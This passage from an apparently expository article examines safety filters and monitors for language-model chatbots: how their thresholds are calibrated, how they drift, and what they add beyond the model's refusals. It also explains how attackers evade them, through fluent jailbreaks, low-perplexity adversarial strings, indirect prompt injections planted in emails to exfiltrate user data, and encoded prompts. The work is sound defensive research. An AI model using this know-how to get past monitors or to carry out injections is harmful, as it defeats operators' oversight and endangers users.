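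The extra case in step 4 stands in for the next, unlabelled output. The method assumes that this output and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new output is then no more likely to go wrong than any of the others, and step 4 already counts it as the worst case. If new cases differ from the calibration set, the guarantee no longer applies.

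The promise also holds only on average, so a filter that keeps harm to 10% overall might let through 5% for one language and 30% for another. Strict limits also require a lot of labelled data. To promise that no more than one case in 100,000 goes wrong, an operator needs at least 99,999 labelled cases, even if the filter makes no mistakes on them.

A filter with a weak score can still meet a guaranteed limit on harm, but only by blocking many good replies. If 20% of replies are harmful and the score is a random number, the filter can bring harmful replies down to 10% of all cases by blocking half of all replies, good and harmful alike. In the German simplification test, a random filter would have left fine-tuned Qwen with 7 or 8 of its 38 points of benefit, compared with 16 for the sequence score.

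Sometimes no useful threshold exists. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) used a related method, Learn Then Test, to decide how many answers a model should sample and which to discard, for instance because the model gave them a low likelihood. They note that the method may be unable to show that any setting meets the target. The system then has to decline the task or give a trivial answer, such as a list of every possible label.

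### Two filters with guarantees

In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) applied conformal risk control to the sequence score. Their system samples several answers to a question and discards any whose summed negative log-probability (the sequence score with its sign reversed) exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if the filter discards every acceptable answer to a question that had at least one. The guarantee therefore limits the help lost, but not the number of wrong answers that remain.

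On a set of trivia questions, with this loss limited to 10%, the filter cut the average number of answers from Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9 to 5.5 per question. The system had already limited to 5% the share of questions for which it sampled no acceptable answer, and the two limits together allow

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

In tests, 13.2% of questions had no acceptable answer left, so the guarantee held. With the filter's own limit at 5%, 8.4% of questions had none left. The stricter filter gave users fewer answers to read, but the extra strictness removed the last acceptable answer to about one question in twenty. The sequence score's bias against long texts probably did little damage here because the answers were at most 36 tokens long.

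Joshi and colleagues' system, MultiRisk, combines harmfulness with uncertainty. It applies three scores to each answer in a fixed order:

- Llama Guard 3's average probability for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm
- its average probability for non-violent crime, defamation and violations of privacy
- the answer's perplexity under the model that wrote it

If any score is above its threshold, the system replaces the answer with "Sorry, I can't answer that." Each filter has a budget that limits the help lost to its refusals, but not the harm that gets through. A separate model rates how unhelpful each refusal is, and the algorithm makes each filter as strict as its budget allows. The algorithm must set the filters in order, because the first one determines which answers reach the second.

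Joshi and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on 500 prompts and tested them on another 500, repeating this for ten random splits. They varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the highest refusal cost in the calibration data. The average costs stayed close to the budgets, so an operator can decide in advance how much helpfulness to give up.

They also report that the answers that got through were less unhelpful in total than with Learn Then Test. But a blocked answer adds nothing to that total, and Learn Then Test blocks fewer answers because it is more cautious and leaves part of the refusal budget unused. Its total is therefore higher. Neither this total nor the budgets measure how much harm the filters stop. To limit harm directly, an operator would need a loss like the one in step 2 and answers labelled as harmful or harmless.

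### When the users change

A threshold set on one collection of messages can produce more false alarms on another, even when both contain ordinary conversations. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Four of the monitors were guard models, and three read a chatbot's internal states. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Over a million harmless prompts, that would mean 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000.

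Chance cannot explain the difference, because the standard error of a 1% rate in 10,000 messages is 0.1 percentage points. Several differences between the two collections might explain it. For example, 46% of the WildChat messages were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS messages, and 28% of the LMSYS messages contained markers in place of personal details.

Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages fixes the false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. Karne checked this on 344 harmful requests that a chatbot refused in blunt wording but answered in milder wording. After the reset, WildGuard missed 258 of them, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245. An operator who calibrates on the wrong collection can therefore get too many false alarms or a filter that catches very little.

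The score itself can also work less well on a new population, and changing the threshold can't fix that. When Hu and colleagues trained MULI on ToxicChat and tested it on prompts from LMSYS, it caught 31% of the toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 67% for a version trained on LMSYS prompts.

Operators can watch for drift without labelling anything by tracking the share of prompts flagged. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the threshold flags 1% of prompts, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a rise in the flag rate to 3% usually means that the threshold no longer fits. But it could also mean that harmful requests have become more common. Automatically resetting the threshold to keep the flag rate at 1% would hide such an increase, so it is worth checking a sample of the flagged prompts first.

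### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

A filter prevents harm only when the chatbot would otherwise have given a harmful answer. To find out how often that happens, Karne put each of the 647 requests to Gemma 4 31B in indirect, plainly direct and blunt wordings, and sampled eight replies to each version. A version counted as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the plainly direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

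The table shows how many of the indirect requests each monitor caught at a 1% false positive rate. The two probes are small classifiers that take Gemma's internal states as input, and Latent Guard compares those states with the typical states for harmful and harmless prompts.

| Monitor | Caught, among requests Gemma refused | Caught, among requests Gemma answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
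| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused, and a monitor can prevent harm only on the answered ones. About six in seven of the requests that Llama Guard 3 caught were ones Gemma would have refused anyway. gpt-oss-safeguard appears to catch both kinds at almost the same rate here, but when the wording was direct, it caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones.

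The evidence mostly suggests that the monitors were wrong to let the milder requests pass, even though Gemma answered them. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in softer wording. For 86% of these, two automatic graders both found at least one of its answers harmful. Pooled across the four guard models, the gap also appeared in all eight categories of harm. Karne's explanation is that chatbots and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests.

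In the cost rule, the risk r should be the probability that the reply will be harmful, not the probability that the request is. If a request is certainly harmful but the model would comply only 3% of the time, r is 3%. Continuation risk is therefore a better input to the rule than a guard model's classification of the prompt.

It also changes the million-prompt example. Suppose the chatbot would refuse 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts on its own, and the 812 that the filter catches include only 50 of the 100 the chatbot would answer. The filter then raises 200 false alarms for every harmful answer it prevents, compared with about 12 for every harmful prompt it catches.

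Adding a second monitor did little to help. Alone, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests. With total false positives held to 1%, no pair missed fewer when either monitor could flag a request, and all seven monitors combined this way missed 184. Each extra monitor uses up part of the allowance for false alarms, and most pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have by chance. The earlier calculation for a stronger check is therefore too optimistic if that check tends to miss the same requests as the first filter. Averaging the scores of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard reduced the misses to 133, but this was the only one of 21 pairs for which averaging beat the best single monitor.

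Retraining a monitor helped much more. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. On new requests that Gemma answered, the guard's catch rate rose from 24% to 89% at the same false positive rate on ordinary messages. But it also flagged 9.4% of harmless XSTest prompts containing alarming words, up from 0.4%. Further training on harmless requests with such words, along with a penalty for departing from the original guard's scores on harmless text, cut this to 4.8% while catching almost as many harmful requests.

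When a guard blocks a prompt, the user sees a fixed refusal, but if the guard lets the prompt through, the model may still refuse. Most published safety figures combine these two kinds of refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately for one guard in front of two open-weight models, using 100 harmful prompts in each test.

| What the guard could read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
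|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the request came in a form it could not read | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The 99% case arises when researchers give the guard the original request during testing. In a real system, the guard receives only what the attacker sends, so the test greatly overstates how well the guard would work.

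These shares show which component refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. A guard that blocks 98 prompts is credited with all of them, even if the model would have refused every one. To measure what a guard adds, an evaluator has to run the same prompts without it. Zhang and colleagues did this for a model that readily answered harmful requests sent as images. Without a guard, 60% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was about the same with two guards that read only text (59% and 61%), but fell to 2% with a guard that could also read images.

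## What happens when someone tries to pass the filter

A threshold works as planned only if new requests resemble the ones used to set it. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can reword a request until one version gets through, so the requests most important to catch may be the least like those used to set the threshold. If the filter relies on the probability of an output, the attacker can also influence that probability.

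### The attacker controls the prompt

The probability of an output y, written P(y | x), always depends on the prompt x, which the user chooses. For example, if someone pastes in an obscure poem and asks for an exact copy, nearly every token of the copy gets a probability close to 1, even though the model would almost never write the poem otherwise.

A jailbreak succeeds by making harmful replies likely, so a filter that blocks unlikely text can miss them. Suppose a short harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 after a blunt request and 0.3 after a jailbreak. Its sequence score rises from -9.2 to -1.2. A filter that blocks scores below -5 would stop the answer after the blunt request, when the model would write it only once in 10,000 tries, but let it through after the jailbreak, when the model would write it almost one time in three.

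A jailbreak raises the total probability of all harmful replies, but a long reply can be worded in so many ways that each version may still have a very low score. The filter still can't use low scores to tell harmful replies from helpful ones, because long helpful answers have low scores for the same reason.

If an operator scored the output without the prompt, an attacker couldn't raise the score by changing the context. But fluent dangerous instructions would still score about the same as other fluent text, and the filter would still flag rare harmless text.

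Continuation risk is a more promising signal against attackers. A successful jailbreak by definition raises the risk of a harmful continuation, so to pass the filter, the attacker has to make the system that estimates this risk underestimate it.

### Perplexity filters on prompts

The best-studied case is a filter on the prompt rather than the output. Automated attacks such as GCG often produce strings that look like random scraps of words and code. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether high perplexity could identify these strings. Their simplest filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A second version splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window's perplexity is above a threshold, which helps when a short piece of nonsense sits in a long ordinary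 prompt. Suppose 90 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3 and ten nonsense tokens have an average of 10. The nonsense raises the whole prompt's perplexity only from about 20 to 40, but the perplexity of its own window is about 22,000.

Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests pass by design. The filter is meant to detect signs of an automated search, and the chatbot still has to refuse plainly worded requests.

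Across five models, no more than 1% of the original attack's prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues then changed the search to also optimize for low perplexity. Nearly all of the new prompts could pass the whole-prompt filter, but prompts that were both predictable and effective were hard to find. The best variant they describe succeeded as a jailbreak 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time.

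The filters also flagged harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6% and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting so many harmless requests would be untenable.

One suggested way to handle flagged prompts is to have a second model paraphrase them, which tends to destroy nonsense strings. Paraphrasing every prompt cut the attack's success rate on the Vicuna model from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack. It also lowered the quality of replies to harmless requests by about 10%. If the system paraphrased only flagged prompts, most users making harmless requests would not notice any loss.

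### Attacks that read like ordinary text

These results depend on attacks looking like nonsense, and many do not. Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against both kinds of attack in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email. In the tests, a user asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry, and the planted text was designed to make the model send the user's private information to the attacker.

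The filter measured the perplexity of the text that the attacker controlled. It caught 75% of unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms. It worked best on windows of 20 tokens, catching about 90% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. But it did poorly against attacks written in natural language, which did not noticeably raise perplexity. On Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when false positives were again limited to 1%.

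Shi and colleagues also warn that no single threshold may suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they tested 21 attacked texts in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Before the attacks, the texts' average perplexities ranged from about 22,000 to 260,000. The attack, which was designed to keep its additions fairly predictable, raised the average in nine cases and lowered it in twelve. A threshold just above the highest original average would have caught only one attack. Howe and colleagues concluded that perplexity could be useful alongside other defences but was not practical on its own. The sample is tiny and seems to include some texts more than once, but perplexity varied much more between texts than the attack changed it in most cases.

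*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an audit in which a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of the five thresholds tested, though 346 of them were successful jailbreaks in fluent language. The paper calls this "a deployment failure rather than a design failure", because the detector was built to catch unreadable attacks. That seems fair, but an operator can't control whether attackers use unreadable or fluent text.

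A fixed collection of attacks can make any defence look better than it is. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions, and attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time, down from 92%. When Shi and colleagues developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. The attack on first-token confidence, made by someone who knew about the detector, had a similar effect.

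### From prompts to outputs

Perplexity filters can catch nonsense strings in prompts, but that success doesn't extend to outputs. A filter catches a machine-made prompt because neither a person nor a model would ordinarily write it. The chatbot itself writes the reply to a successful jailbreak, using tokens to which it assigns high probability, so the reply can be fluent even when the prompt is full of nonsense.

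The two main weaknesses also apply to scoring replies. Replies about code or mathematics can have unusual scores for harmless reasons, so one threshold is unlikely to suit every topic. Attackers can also look for versions of a request that keep the reply's score on the safe side of the threshold.

Attackers can choose every token of a prompt, but they can only influence the model's reply, and the reply has to contain something they can use. This helps filters that classify replies by meaning, but is little help to filters based on likelihood.

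### Behaviours that keep some probability

Two groups of theorems suggest that some of these weaknesses are fundamental, although both need strong assumptions. The first comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

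Here α is the initial weight of the badly behaved source, P₋. Safety training may make α tiny. But once the model has read a prompt s, the weight becomes

α P₋(s) / (α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s))

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the chance that a text came from a harmful source. A prompt that is much more typical of the badly behaved source shifts the model towards it. In the invented example below, α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely under the badly behaved source as under the other one.

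| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the badly behaved source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 99% |

The theorem scores behaviour from -1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). It assumes that the badly behaved source has an average score of γ or lower after any prompt, where γ is negative. It also assumes that each further sentence from that source favours it over the other by more than β on average, measured as a difference in log-probability. Then some prompt of about

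(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. In the example, β is about 4.6, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives about four sentences. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only one and a half sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

Generating several replies and keeping the least harmful one doesn't help much either. With n replies, the required prompt grows by (ln n) / β, so choosing the best of 100 adds one sentence in the example. A filter that can refuse has an advantage because it could block all 100 replies if it recognised every harmful one, and the theorem does not rule that out.

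The main question is whether real models fit the theorem's assumptions. The formula that turns a model's raw scores into token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so in principle every text has some probability. But the theorem also requires the bad behaviour to come from a distinct source that stays bad and distinguishable as the text gets longer. A model might have a small chance of writing a harmful sentence without containing any such source.

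Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, with a version trained to behave badly standing in for the bad source. Their estimates implied that about three sentences would be enough to bring out bad behaviour, and the chatbot's behaviour did deteriorate at about that length. This supports the theory for the behaviours they tested, although the stand-in was trained separately and isn't a component of the original model. They also found that the model's own well-behaved replies counteract the attacker's text during a conversation, so the attacker needs more of it. Limiting prompt length might help, since better-behaved models generally require longer prompts before they misbehave. Safety training may complicate this, because it seemed to make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which shortens the prompt needed.

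### Filters with less computing power than the model

Operators want filters to be fast and cheap to run, so a filter usually does much less computation than the chatbot it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this difference can make a filter fail. For any sufficiently varied supply of harmless prompts, there is a model and a set of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

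The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are sealed messages that are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. A model with enough time can therefore open a message that a fast filter can't. Nobody has proved that such puzzles are secure, but cryptographers have proposed several kinds based on different hard problems.

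The result implies that a prompt-perplexity filter much faster than the model would do little better than chance, with an AUC close to 0.5. The perplexities of harmful and harmless prompts must look practically the same, or the filter could use them to tell the prompts apart. A filter that checks the reply could still do well, because by then the model has decoded the message and may be answering it in plain language.

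A second theorem covers filters on outputs, including some with more computing power than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognise. The theorem measures harm by a reply's eventual effects, which may take far more computation to work out than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. The theorem does not imply that a filter must miss plain-English instructions for making a bomb.

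Both theorems show only that at least one model defeats the filters. The model in the first proof looks for hidden messages and follows them. Ball and colleagues admit that this may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the results as applying to any filter-based system, which is true only if the model behind the filter can be any model.

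Experiments suggest that the problem also affects ordinary models. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. When they disguised the prompts with simple codes, it let through 66% to 88%. These figures cover only the filter, and a chatbot might fail to decode some of the prompts or refuse them. Still, the theorem describes the kind of gap that arises when a large model can read a disguise and a small filter can't.

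Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs about as much computation as the model itself, along with access to its internal workings. That is a reasonable goal for anyone who needs a guarantee against every possible attack, but the evidence doesn't show that a filter meant to stop most attacks needs this much.

### Raising the cost of an attack

A filter can be useful without stopping everyone. Shi and colleagues note that defences usually make an attack harder and more resource-intensive, but not impossible. Jain and colleagues likewise argue that a defence has value if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. The search they tested already took 513,000 model evaluations.

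However, attackers can choose the cheapest method that still works. Suppose a nonsense string costs $10 to find and a readable attack costs $12. If a perplexity filter raised the cost of the nonsense string to $1,000, the attacker could switch to the readable attack and spend only $2 more. The real figures may not be much higher, since Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

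Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of 50 attempts gets through 92% of the time. Blocking an account after three flags would cut the chance of any success to 14% per account, though the attacker could open another. But blocking accounts this way requires a low false positive rate. At the windowed perplexity filter's rate of 9%, a harmless user would collect three flags in about 33 prompts on average, compared with 300 at a rate of 1%.

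Such attacks don't undermine a filter's results where nobody is trying to get past it. Shi and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns harm in normal use, from security, which concerns deliberate manipulation. The filter on simplified words dealt only with safety. A reader who wants an easier word has no reason to trick the system, so low probability can remain a useful sign of error.

Even when its users are honest, a tool that simplifies or summarises emails and web pages can be attacked, because it reads text from strangers, any of whom could have planted instructions in it.
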